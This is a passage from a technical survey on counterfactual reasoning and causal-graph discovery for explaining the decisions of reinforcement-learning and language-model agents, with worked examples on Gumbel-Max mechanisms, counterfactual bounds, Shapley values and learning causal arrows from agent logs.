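As Oberst and Sontag acknowledge, no data can show that a variable follows the Gumbel-Max mechanism. The case for it depends on whether counterfactual stability is a reasonable requirement. Haugh and Singal argue in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (2022) that this varies with the application.

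In one example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Counterfactual stability still allows this patient a bad outcome under treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not of "bad". The Gumbel-Max mechanism gives the bad outcome a probability of about 6%, while intervals stacked in the order bad, better, best give it a probability of zero.

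Counterfactual stability can also rule out the true counterfactual outcome. In the earlier Blackjack example, the player drew a 4 to soft 17 and reached 21, but would have had 12 after drawing the same card to soft 18. Totals of 21 and 12 each have a probability of 1/13 from either hand, so both ratios are 1 and the condition rules out 12. The Gumbel-Max mechanism gives an 81% chance of 21 and a 19% chance of 18. The condition assumes that an outcome means the same thing in different circumstances, but here the same card produces different totals.

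Even where the condition is appropriate, it does not determine a single counterfactual answer. Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-Max is the only mechanism that satisfies it for every set of probabilities, and Haugh and Singal show that it is not. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* instead assumes a form of monotonicity in the noise for categorical states and actions, which restricts the model's counterfactuals but not the policies or environments it can represent. The paper estimates that a simulated patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if a clinician had overruled an AI assistant at one step. That estimate depends on the monotonicity assumption, which the simulated records cannot test.

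### Bounds over every compatible mechanism

Instead of choosing a mechanism, an analyst can compute the range of answers that all compatible mechanisms give. Let $p$ be the probability of the logged action in the logged state, and $q$ the probability of some action in the altered state. The counterfactual probability of that action then satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{q - (1 - p)}{p}\right) \le P \le \min\left(1,\; \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

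For the agent that picked action 1 in state A, $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.8$. The noise values that produce action 1 have a total probability of 0.3 in state A and 0.8 in state B. Since the values that produce action 0 in state A total only 0.7, values with a probability of at least 0.1 must produce action 1 in both states. The counterfactual probability of action 1 in state B is therefore between 1/3 and 1. After a logged action 0, it is between 5/7 and 1. The threshold mechanism gives 1 in the first case and 5/7 in the second. For the Blackjack player who deviated by sticking in state A, the range is 0 to 1, which contains the program's answer but gives no information.

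*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) applies bounds of this kind to the next state in an MDP. An earlier general method considers every function from state-action pairs to next states, and with 10 states and 4 actions there are $10^{40}$ of them. Lally and colleagues prove that the bounds for each altered state-action pair depend only on that pair's transition probabilities and those of the logged pair, so simple formulas can replace the enumeration.

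Bounds without assumptions are often too wide to use, so the paper adds two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that the counterfactual probability of the logged outcome is at least its ordinary probability in the altered state, and that the counterfactual probability of an outcome that was possible but didn't happen is at most its ordinary probability there. The paper's formulas, applied to the four actions, give the last row of this table.

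| Method | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-Max | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Bounds without assumptions | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Bounds with both assumptions | 50–100% | 0% | 0–50% |

Lally and colleagues argue that the two assumptions are not very restrictive because they narrow the bounds only slightly. The average width was 0.08 with the assumptions and 0.10 without them in a fairly predictable grid world, and 0.55 and 0.65 in a less predictable one. But these averages leave out every transition with an upper bound of zero. Counterfactual stability often sets the upper bound to zero, so the comparison understates what the assumptions exclude. They would exclude the Blackjack total of 12, for example. For environments where an expert rejects the assumptions,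 Lally and colleagues also provide formulas that don't use them.

They then looked for the actions that would have given the best result under the least favourable compatible mechanism. In a simulation of a slippery frozen lake, these actions had an average worst-case value of 37, against 3 for actions chosen with the Gumbel-Max mechanism. Actions chosen for the worst case must do at least as well on this measure, so the useful finding is the size of the gap.

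All of this treats the transition probabilities as known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, estimate them from trajectories, put a confidence interval around each one, and compute bounds that allow for both kinds of uncertainty. In a test where the true value of a policy was 333, they obtained these average bounds:

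| Trajectories | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

With a million trajectories, almost all the remaining width comes from not knowing the mechanism, and more data would not remove it.

The 2026 method also finds the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to reach a given expected reward, whichever compatible mechanism is true. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most counterfactual paths out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% would have reached it. The Gumbel-Max mechanism often underestimated the number of changes needed. An explanation based on it could therefore attribute a failure to a single action even though changing that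 action would not reliably have prevented the failure.

### Agents that choose words

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command or the number of a menu option. It produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Each draw is a choice among many thousands of unordered options, so the problem of choosing a mechanism arises at every token.

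Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build the mechanism for choosing tokens into the program. Their sampler picks tokens by the Gumbel-Max rule and stores the state of the random number generator at each position, so abduction, the step that recovers the noise, involves no guesswork. To find out how the text would have continued after a different word, they replace the word and generate the rest with the same noise. For text that another sampler produced, the same calculation would depend on an assumption about how that sampler worked.

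They tested two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral, on 2,000 questions. In each answer they replaced one random token, once in the first half and once in the second, and regenerated what followed. The new text needed fewer edits to match the original when they reused the stored noise than when they drew fresh noise. The same was true when the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, a common practice that removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability. The result shows that reusing the noise preserves wording, but it can't show that Gumbel-Max is the right mechanism for a different sampler.

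Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama 3 invent census records, changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record. For most of the men, income stayed the same or fell when they became women, and for most of the women, it stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would have missed the effect. But the sample had only 114 fictional people.

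Reusing noise token by token can give misleading answers about an agent's decisions. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If we ask what the agent would have done had it met a lion in a jungle, token-level inference raises the probability of the token "2", even though option 2 in the jungle is to face the lion. If the two situations offer different numbers of options, some options have no recovered noise.

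Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. They perform abduction on this meaning instead of the tokens and compute a counterfactual meaning for the new situation. They then favour the actions that fit the counterfactual meaning, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose them in that situation. An expert can define the possible meanings, or another language model can propose them. The method needs many samples from the agent's model but no access to its internals.

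One experiment altered the internals of GPT-2 XL, an older model, so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether each person's profession stayed the same. Another changed a word in a prompt and checked the emotion of the text that followed. The table shows how often the most probable meaning changed.

| Test | Inference on meaning | Inference on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% |
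| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |
| Meanings proposed by a language model, Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 67% |

These figures show that the method works as intended, but they don't measure accuracy. The method infers the counterfactual from the logged meaning, so it tends to keep that meaning, and it scores higher on the test for doing so. If changing a word in the prompt really would have changed the emotion, a low rate of change would be an error.

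The choice of meanings also affects the answer. If the analyst classifies actions as cautious or brave, hiding from the bear makes both hiding from the lion and running away from it more likely. If the categories are hiding and not hiding, only hiding becomes more likely. Pona and colleagues advise against categories that are too coarse or too fine, but leave the balance to expert judgement or to the model that proposes the categories. They present only illustrative cases from their tests on text-based adventure games, which are the closest of their tests to an agent at work. All the models in both papers are far smaller than those behind the leading agents of 2026.

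## What an arrow between two state features means

Only intra-state edges, such as the arrow from humidity to crop weight, make Wang and colleagues' causal score differ from saliency for features of the current state. Without these edges, changing one feature would leave the others at their logged values, and the two scores would be equal under additive noise.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses a two-layer causal graph. Every arrow runs from a state feature or action in one step to a feature or outcome of the next, so features of the same state cannot influence one another.

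Wang and colleagues argue that in a graph without intra-state edges, changing one feature leaves the others as they were, which can produce an impossible state. They concede that an MDP, by definition, doesn't allow one feature to affect another at the same step. They didn't need to concede this, because an MDP gives a probability for each complete next state and doesn't restrict how the features within that state depend on one another.

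The restriction comes from an extra assumption by Yu and colleagues that, given the present state and action, the features of the next state arise independently. They find this natural because people tend to divide the world into independent components. They also assume faithfulness, which means that independence in the data reflects a missing arrow and not a coincidence. From these assumptions they prove that no arrow joins features at the same step, so the absence of such arrows is a consequence of the assumptions rather than a discovery from the data.

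The irrigated field violates the independence assumption. Today's rain raises today's humidity, which affects today's growth, so humidity helps predict the crop's weight even when all of yesterday's variables are known. Lunar Lander, one of Yu and colleagues' test environments, also violates it. The main engine's two random draws push the craft sideways and upwards at once. The formulas in the source code imply that, at a tilt of $\theta$, the two pushes have a covariance proportional to $-\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which is zero when the craft is upright but not when it is tilted.

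However, an arrow between the lander's two speeds would also be wrong, because neither speed causes the other. Researchers in automated planning have long used such arrows without a causal meaning. In *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression* (2013), an arrow between two next-step variables means that an action's effects on them are correlated. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a robot that carries coffee and mail down a hallway and may arrive with everything, lose the coffee, or lose both. An analyst can remove the arrow between the two losses by merging them into a single variable, or by adding a variable for what happened in the hallway. Yu and colleagues similarly treat contact by the lander's two legs as a single feature.

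In *Beware of Instantaneous Dependence in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) allow the noise terms of different features to be correlated without drawing an arrow between the features. They prove that a model without these correlations can lead an agent to a worse policy. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. A model that treats them as independent gets each feature's probability right, but it puts the chance that both are 1 at a quarter instead of a half. It would undervalue an action that is rewarded only when both are 1. The correlations improve predictions, but they don't show what would happen to one feature if someone changed the other.

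### A car with two distances

The policy uses the car's distance to the goal, $D$, but not its distance from the start, $X$. Suppose the road is 100 metres long and the car brakes once $D$ is 20 or less. At $X = 79$ and $D = 21$, the car is still accelerating. What would it have done if $X$ had been 81, or if $D$ had been 19?

| Graph | Set $X$ to 81 | Set $D$ to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to D$ | $D$ becomes 19, car brakes | $X$ stays at 79, car brakes |
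| $D \to X$ | $D$ stays at 21, car accelerates | $X$ becomes 81, car brakes |
| No arrow | $D$ stays at 21, car accelerates | $X$ stays at 79, car brakes |

Wang and colleagues draw the arrow from $X$ to $D$, which is why the two distances have the same peak score in their experiment. With either of the other graphs, $X$ would score zero.

Logs from this road can't be used to tell which graph is right, because $D = 100 - X$ and $X = 100 - D$ both hold exactly in every row. A regression in either direction leaves no residual, so comparing residuals doesn't help. Wang and colleagues' simulator updates $X$ and then subtracts it from the length of the road to get $D$, but a simulator that updated $D$ and subtracted it to get $X$ would produce the same trajectories.

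The arrow also solves only half of the problem of impossible states. In Wang and colleagues' graph, setting $D$ to 19 leaves $X$ at 79, because changing an effect does not change its cause. The two distances then add up to 98 metres on a 100-metre road. If the arrow were reversed, setting $X$ would leave $D$ unchanged, which causes the same problem. Drawing arrows in both directions would create a cycle, and the equations could no longer be solved in causal order.

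In a two-layer graph where each distance has its own update equation, the inconsistency never goes away. If the analyst adds 2 metres to $X$ alone, the distances add up to 102 at every later step. But the analyst can still move the car in a consistent way by changing its velocity one step earlier, which affects both distances. (Yu and colleagues' rule for finding arrows would have trouble with this car, since either distance makes the other redundant.)

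Wang and colleagues defend their arrow by saying that the path travelled causes the measurement of the remaining distance. But the two distances depend on the positions of the start line, the car and the goal. Moving the car changes both distances, moving the goal changes only $D$, and moving the start line changes only $X$. If $D$ is a rangefinder reading, the positions of the car and the goal cause it, and the distance on the odometer does not.

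The answer to the question about $X = 81$ therefore depends on what changes. The car would have braked if it had been 2 metres further along the road, but accelerated if the start line had been 2 metres further back. The score Wang and colleagues report for $X$ is correct for the car's position, but misleading as a score for the distance from the start.

### Relations that hold by definition

In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) explain why such relations do not fit into an ordinary SCM. An SCM lets the analyst set all its variables at once to any combination of values. But nobody can set a patient's "good" cholesterol to 70, "bad" cholesterol to 120 and the total of the two to 180, because 70 and 120 make 190. The total is the sum of its parts, not an effect of them. They find the same problem when a model includes a weight in both pounds and kilograms,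 or the coordinates of one point in two systems.

This suggests testing an intra-state edge by asking whether someone could, at least in principle, set the two features independently. A field could have a humidity of 0.22 and a crop weighing 0.44, or the same humidity and a heavier crop. A car on a 100-metre road cannot have $X = 81$ and $D = 21$. So humidity and crop weight are candidates for a causal arrow, but the two distances are not.

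Beckers and colleagues treat definitional relations as separate constraints that every solution of the causal equations must satisfy. An intervention can then conflict with a constraint. In one of their examples, the temperature is 35 °C, or 95 °F, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C. The causal equation sets the Celsius value. If the analyst sets the Fahrenheit value to 104 (40 °C) and leaves that equation in place, no solution exists. The analyst has to disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation so that it can rise to 40.

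Choosing what to disconnect amounts to choosing how the change comes about. Consider a point with coordinates $(3, 4)$, which is 5 units from the origin, and suppose its horizontal coordinate had been 4. Beckers and colleagues describe three ways to make this change:

| How the point moves | New position |
|---|---|
| Horizontally | (4, 4) |
| Straight out from the origin | (4, 5.33) |
| In a circle around the origin | (4, 3) |

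For the car, the constraint is $X + D = L$, where $L$ is the length of the road. Raising $X$ by 2 means moving the car forward if $L$ is held fixed and $D$ adjusts, or lengthening the road behind the car if $D$ is held fixed and $L$ adjusts. The analyst has to specify which change is meant to use the formalism, but can't learn from it which one the user had in mind.

Constraints can also be inequalities. In Blackjack, an ace counted as 11 plus any other card makes at least 12. Wang and colleagues compute the ace's score by switching the ace on and off. If the player's total stays at 9, switching the ace on produces a hand that cannot exist.

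### What the network reads and what moves its action

The car shows that "Does $X$ matter to the policy?" combines two questions. One is whether the network reads $X$ as an input, and here it doesn't. The other is whether a change in the world that alters $X$ would also alter the action, and the answer depends on which change it is. Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have argued over the same distinction. To measure how much each feature adds to the prediction, they have to fill in the features not yet revealed, and they disagree about how to do it.

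*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) aims to explain only the algorithm. Its example is a function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. Suppose both are 1. If we draw the missing feature from its distribution given the known one, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is then 0.25, although the function ignores $x_2$. If we instead draw the missing feature from its overall distribution, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is zero.

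Janzing and colleagues justify the second approach as an intervention on the algorithm's inputs, which they distinguish from the true features of the world. Setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the corresponding true features affect one another. Querying the car's policy with an impossible pair of distances is such an intervention, and the analyst can interpret the result without a disputed causal graph. This is the right method for finding out whether a policy uses an input it is supposed to ignore.

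The main objection is that the training data may never have included such a combination, so the network's output could be erratic. Someone interested in the algorithm can reply that an erratic output is still a fact about the algorithm, and an important one if a sensor might fail. But that fact does little to explain an ordinary decision.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead let an intervention on one feature affect the others, as it would in the world. They argue that Janzing and colleagues' approach captures only direct effects, so it ignores root causes that act through other features, such as genetic markers. In one of their examples, a model predicts about 6,100 and 6,200 bicycle rentals for one day in October and one in December, both with a temperature of about 13 °C. Varying the inputs separately gives nearly the same explanation for both days,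 based on temperature. Causal Shapley values also credit the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

The difficulty is that the credit depends on the graph. Heskes and colleagues show this for a model that ignores $x_1$ and predicts $\beta x_2$, using several graphs that produce the same data. We can apply their formulas to the car by imagining a policy that is linear in $D$:

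| Method | Credit to $X$ | Credit to $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the inputs separately | 0% | 100% |
| $X \to D$, average over both orders | 50% | 50% |
| $X \to D$, reveal the cause first | 100% | 0% |
| $D \to X$, or a hidden common cause | 0% | 100% |

In the third row, the only feature that the policy reads gets no credit. Heskes and colleagues note that revealing causes first may match how people assign blame in a chain of events, but it is fragile. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from $x_1$ to $x_2$, the credit for $x_1$ falls to 0 and the credit for $x_2$ rises to 1/2.

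A critic can object that a policy's explanation should not change when only the graph changes. Heskes and colleagues can answer that the same policy does respond to different events in different worlds. For example, a change of season changes the prediction if seasons affect temperature, but not otherwise. This answer only helps if the analyst has the right graph. They acknowledge that a complete graph is rarely available, so their method has the analyst specify a partial causal order and, for each group of features without an order, whether a common cause or mutual influence links them. They leave to future user studies whether these explanations serve people better. *cc-Shapley* (2026), subtitled "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context", continues the debate.

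The two approaches address different questions, and an explanation of an agent's action can include both results. Heskes and colleagues split each feature's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. For humidity, the direct effect applies when the sensor misreads, and the total effect applies when the air is damper. For the car, the direct effect of $X$ is zero, and the analyst can report the effect of moving the car as the effect of the car's position.

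### Effects that only look simultaneous

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) assumes that no variable affects another at the same instant, because physical causes take time. Same-time dependence appears when the log records states less often than the process changes them. According to *seq2cause* (2026), common reasons for this include limited logging resolution and batching, and same-time effects can't be inferred from one trajectory without further assumptions.

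Suppose humidity and crop weight change twice a day, at noon and in the evening, but the log contains only the evening values. Over each half-day, 0.8 of the humidity carries over and a random disturbance of the same typical size adds to it. The crop gains 0.01 for each unit of humidity half a day earlier:

$$H_{\text{evening}} = 0.8\,H_{\text{noon}} + \varepsilon_H \qquad C_{\text{evening}} = C_{\text{noon}} + 0.01\,H_{\text{noon}} + \varepsilon_C$$

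Evening humidity has no effect on the evening crop, but noon humidity affects both. Hyttinen and colleagues would connect the two evening values with a two-headed arrow, their sign for a common cause that the log has missed. If an analyst instead draws an arrow from humidity to crop weight and fits a regression that includes the previous evening's values, the slope for humidity is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{1 + 0.8^2} = 0.0049$$

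This slope doesn't match the effect of either intervention the analyst might have in mind. Changing the humidity only in the evening would not affect that evening's crop, and changing it from noon onwards would have an effect of 0.01 per unit. But if the humidity at noon lasted until the evening, the slope would be 0.01, and the arrow would correctly describe the effect of a change that lasts from noon to evening.

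Zhu and colleagues give the general formula for a linear process $s_{t+1} = A s_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$ when the log keeps only every $k$th state:

$$\tilde s_{t+1} = A^k\,\tilde s_t + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} A^l\,\varepsilon_{1+tk-l}$$

The sum mixes disturbances from several features and time steps, so the noise terms in the log are generally correlated even if the original ones were independent. An effect in $A$ can also be missing from $A^k$. *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) gives an example where keeping every second step removes a delayed effect and creates a large same-time one. A delayed effect can disappear, for instance, if $x_1$ becomes $0.5x_1 + x_2$ at each step and $x_2$ becomes $-0.5x_2$, plus noise. The effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$ over two steps is then $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

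Sometimes no single arrow is right. In *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024), $X$ affects $Y$ one second later, and $Y$ affects $X$ a second after that. In a log with one entry every two seconds, each variable can seem to affect the other immediately. But leaving out same-time arrows can also be a mistake. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) examined measurements from a computer system where same-time and one-step effects made up most of the true structure. The same-time arrows it inferred were less precise, though, because heavy load moved many measurements together.

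A log that averages over each time step can be easier to interpret than one that records only the last moment. According to *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024), if a process is linear and each entry averages enough raw steps, delayed effects look like same-time effects, and methods designed for same-time effects can recover them. Nonlinear processes have no such guarantee. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) found that averages over many independent samples are certain to preserve causal relations only if those relations are linear, apart from a constant.

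The crop's growth is not linear in humidity. Suppose a humidity of 0.5 is ideal for a given amount of water and sun. A day split evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 also averages 0.5, but the crop would grow 0.0007 less than on a day at a constant 0.5. This difference is as large as the effect on the crop of raising humidity by 0.1 on the irrigation day.

A same-time arrow is therefore a fair summary when the cause stays roughly constant throughout the step, the effect doesn't act back on it within the step, and nothing unrecorded drives both. The question must also be about changing the cause for the whole step. Wang and colleagues' simulated field meets these conditions because each day has one humidity value, which the crop equation uses directly. In a real field, humidity varies over the day, and a heavier crop can raise it because plants release water into the air. It would be better there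 to record the field's state every hour and draw the arrows from one hour to the next.

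## Learning the causal graph from an agent's own logs

Wang and colleagues assume the analyst already knows the causal arrows among the state features. An expert could draw them for a field or a car, but there may be no expert on an unfamiliar environment with dozens of variables. The analyst then has to infer the graph from the same logs used to fit the regressions.

An arrow between variables at different time steps must point forwards in time, so the analyst only has to find out whether it exists. For two features of the same state, the analyst also has to find the arrow's direction.

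### Testing each possible arrow

Yu and colleagues run one statistical test for each possible arrow. The inputs $u$ are the present state features and actions, and the outputs $v$ are the next state's features and outcomes such as a crash. Their rule is

$$u_i \in \mathrm{Pa}(v_j) \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of" and $u_{-i}$ stands for all the other inputs. An input is a parent of an output if it still carries information about that output once all the other inputs are known.

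We must condition on the other inputs because the inputs are correlated. The irrigation agent gives more water on sunny days, so yesterday's sunshine can help predict today's crop weight, even though it affects that weight only through yesterday's water and crop weight. If we left those two variables out of the test, we would add a false arrow from yesterday's sunshine to today's crop weight.

Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds exactly the right parents under the two assumptions from the previous section, independent features and faithfulness. The parents are then the same whichever policy produced the data. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of rule for arrows into the reward and also rules out same-time arrows. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) states a similar result, assuming no hidden common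 causes.

For Lunar Lander, Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 steps from a trained policy. They tested each of nine inputs (seven state features and two engine throttles) against each of ten outputs, for a total of 90 tests. They set the threshold for accepting an arrow at 0.05. If this is a p-value, as is usual for such tests, chance alone could add four or five false arrows. A higher threshold admits more arrows, and they prove that this can only improve the predictions of an ideally fitted model, so good predictions are not evidence that every arrow is real.

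They tested their method in a separate, artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and known dependencies. One variable and a clock both rise over time without affecting each other, so a method could mistake their correlation for a dependency. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies. Running the tests separately on each action's data recovered 97.0%, and a neural network's attention weights, without any tests, recovered 90.0%. The noise in this environment is independent for each variable, as the method assumes, so these figures don't show how accurate the Lunar Lander graph is.

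The attention weights were misleading in a similar way in a StarCraft II task where the agent has to produce as many soldiers as possible. The agent builds more supply depots as the game goes on, and the network gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 in explaining the number of depots. The tests removed the arrow from the clock to the number of depots.

An older method, the PC algorithm, doesn't need to know the order of the variables in time. It starts with a connection between every pair and removes one whenever it finds a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the pair independent. It then works out as many directions as it can. Ni gives an example in which it can't find any:

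$$X \to Y \to W \qquad X \leftarrow Y \to W \qquad X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow W$$

In all three graphs, $X$ and $W$ are independent given $Y$, and no other independence holds. If the relations are linear, with slopes $b$ and $c$, changing $X$ by one unit changes $W$ by $bc$ in the first graph and has no effect on $W$ in the other two.

### Finding the direction from the residuals

Assuming additive noise can make it possible to identify a causal direction that independence tests can't determine. The analyst regresses each of two variables on the other and keeps the direction in which the residuals are independent of the predictor. Hoyer and colleagues showed this for two variables in 2008, and Peters and colleagues extended it to larger graphs.

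For example, suppose $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Regressing $Y$ on $X$ leaves $N$ as the residual, which has the same distribution for both values of $X$. If we regress $X$ on $Y$ instead, the residual is zero when $Y$ is −2 or −1, because $X$ must be −1, and when $Y$ is 1 or 2, because $X$ must be 1. But when $Y$ is 0, $X$ could be either, and the residual is −1 or 1. The spread of these residuals depends on $Y$, so the arrow must run from $X$ to $Y$.

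The residuals from a regression in the wrong direction are still uncorrelated with $Y$ because, as Ni points out, least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated with the predictor. The analyst therefore needs a test that can detect any kind of dependence.

The method fails if the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed. For $Y = \varphi X + N$, the reverse regression has the slope

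$$\tilde\varphi = \frac{\varphi\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\varphi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

When $Y$ is a linear function of $X$ plus independent noise, and both $X$ and the noise are normal, the residual from regressing $X$ on $Y$ is uncorrelated with $Y$. For jointly normal variables this implies independence, so both directions pass the independence test, however large the sample. Normal noise doesn't cause this problem when the function is curved. Peters and colleagues list a few other exceptions, but these require a precise match between the function and the distributions of the cause and the noise.

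"Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models" proposes an algorithm called RESIT for more than two variables. RESIT regresses each variable on all the others and places the one whose residuals depend least on the other variables last in the causal order. It then removes that variable and repeats the process with the rest. A second pass deletes unnecessary arrows. Given unlimited data and a perfect independence test, RESIT finds the correct graph if the noise is additive, there are no hidden common causes or loops, and the model is not one of the exceptions, such as linear functions with Gaussian noise, where the causal direction can't be identified. In practice, an early mistake affects every later step, and large numbers of variables require very large samples.

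An agent's logs make direction-finding harder in several ways:

- **Weak effects.** On the irrigation day, raising the humidity by 0.1 would have added 0.0007 to the crop's weight, while the random bonus varies over a range of 0.03. Kap (2021), in *The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, varied the noise from 1% to 10,000% of the cause's own variation and found that RESIT can miss the true direction at some levels.
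- **Poorly fitted regressions.** If a straight line replaces a curve, the residuals can depend on the predictor even in the correct direction.
- **Yes-or-no features.** Ni notes that for categorical variables, models in either direction can produce the same data unless the analyst restricts the mechanism or the noise.

Peters and colleagues assume additive noise only to find the graph, and they say they do not claim to predict counterfactuals. An analyst who finds the graph this way and then recovers the noise by subtraction relies on the assumption twice. If the noise is not additive, both the graph's arrows and the recovered noise may be wrong.

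### One regression for each pair

*CausalXRL* replaces the independence tests with estimates of effects. For each ordered pair of quantities, such as the number of barracks and the number of soldiers, its procedure is:

1. Compute how much the second quantity changes from each log entry to the next.
2. Fit a Bayesian sum of regression trees that predicts this change from the first quantity and all the remaining ones.
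3. Compare the predicted change when the first quantity is one standard deviation above its mean with the prediction when it is at its mean.
4. Draw an arrow if the central 95% of the estimated effects are all above zero or all below it.

This took 0.3 seconds for Lunar Lander, compared with 12.6 for the PC algorithm, and 0.5 seconds compared with 20.9 for a small version of the strategy game MicroRTS with 14 quantities. *CausalXRL* also argues that methods based on independence tests scale badly because the number of tests can grow very quickly with the number of variables. That is true of PC, which tries many conditioning sets, but Yu and colleagues' rule needs only one test per pair.

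The procedure allows loops. In one MicroRTS situation, having more ranged units reduced the later growth in heavy units (strength −0.88), and having more heavy units reduced the later growth in ranged units (−0.55). The two effects are compatible because each arrow runs from a present quantity to a later change. The loop disappears if we draw a separate copy of each quantity for every time step.

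Loops within a single time step are harder to handle. Ni considers the equations $X = aY + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = bX + \varepsilon_Y$, which hold at the same time. Since $\varepsilon_X$ affects $X$, which affects $Y$, the noise in the first equation is correlated with its own parent:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \varepsilon_X) = \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_X)}{1 - ab}$$

An ordinary regression of $X$ on $Y$ therefore doesn't estimate $a$, and its residual isn't the noise.

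The choice of a 95% interval also affects the graph. When *CausalXRL* moved from a 90% interval to a 95% one, five arrows disappeared, including two that follow from the rules of the game, in which bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units. A 99% interval removed three more, including both arrows between heavy and ranged units. A strict threshold can remove a real effect that occurs only in some situations. For instance, a barracks adds soldiers only when the player can pay for them. *CausalXRL* suggests grouping similar situations and drawing an arrow if the effect is consistent within any group.

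A stricter threshold would not remove other errors, which arise because the published algorithm leaves out the present value of the quantity whose change it predicts. Suppose a quantity tends to return to its average, so that its next change is −0.5 times its present value in standard units. Another quantity, correlated with it at 0.8 but with no effect on it, would then appear to have an effect of −0.4. With enough data, the confidence interval around −0.4 would exclude zero at any level.

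The procedure also assumes no hidden common causes, on the grounds that the log includes all the relevant state variables. But the MicroRTS variables count units and don't record their positions. If enemy soldiers approach the base, the agent may build heavy units while the enemy kills the agent's workers. From the counts alone, the heavy units could seem to cause the loss of workers.

### Why a competent agent's logs are poor evidence

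Suppose an agent has to keep a number $s$ close to zero. Its action $a$ is added to the state, so $s' = s + a$, and its policy is always $a = -0.5s$. In every row of the log, the next state is half the present one. If we fit $s' = \alpha s + \beta a$, any coefficients with $\alpha - 0.5\beta = 0.5$ match the log perfectly:

| Coefficient of $s$ | Coefficient of $a$ | Prediction under the policy | Effect on $s'$ of raising $a$ by 1 |
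|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.5s$ | rises by 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.5s$ | none |
| 0 | −1 | $0.5s$ | falls by 1 |

Only the first row is true, but we could not learn this from more of this agent's data. The first and last rows give opposite predictions about what a different action would do.

Independence tests don't help, because $s$ and $a$ determine each other. Once one is known, the other adds no information about the next state, so Yu and colleagues' rule removes the arrows from both. This leaves the next state without parents, although either variable predicts it perfectly.

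The irrigation agent has the same problem. The amount of water it gives is an exact function of the day's humidity, crop weight and radiation, so a test that conditions on all three would find no arrow from water to the next day's crop. An expert's graph avoids this by having yesterday's radiation affect today's crop only through yesterday's crop weight and water. The crop regression can then leave radiation out. Because radiation varies, yesterday's water still varies among days with the same values of the other parents, and the regression can estimate water's effect.

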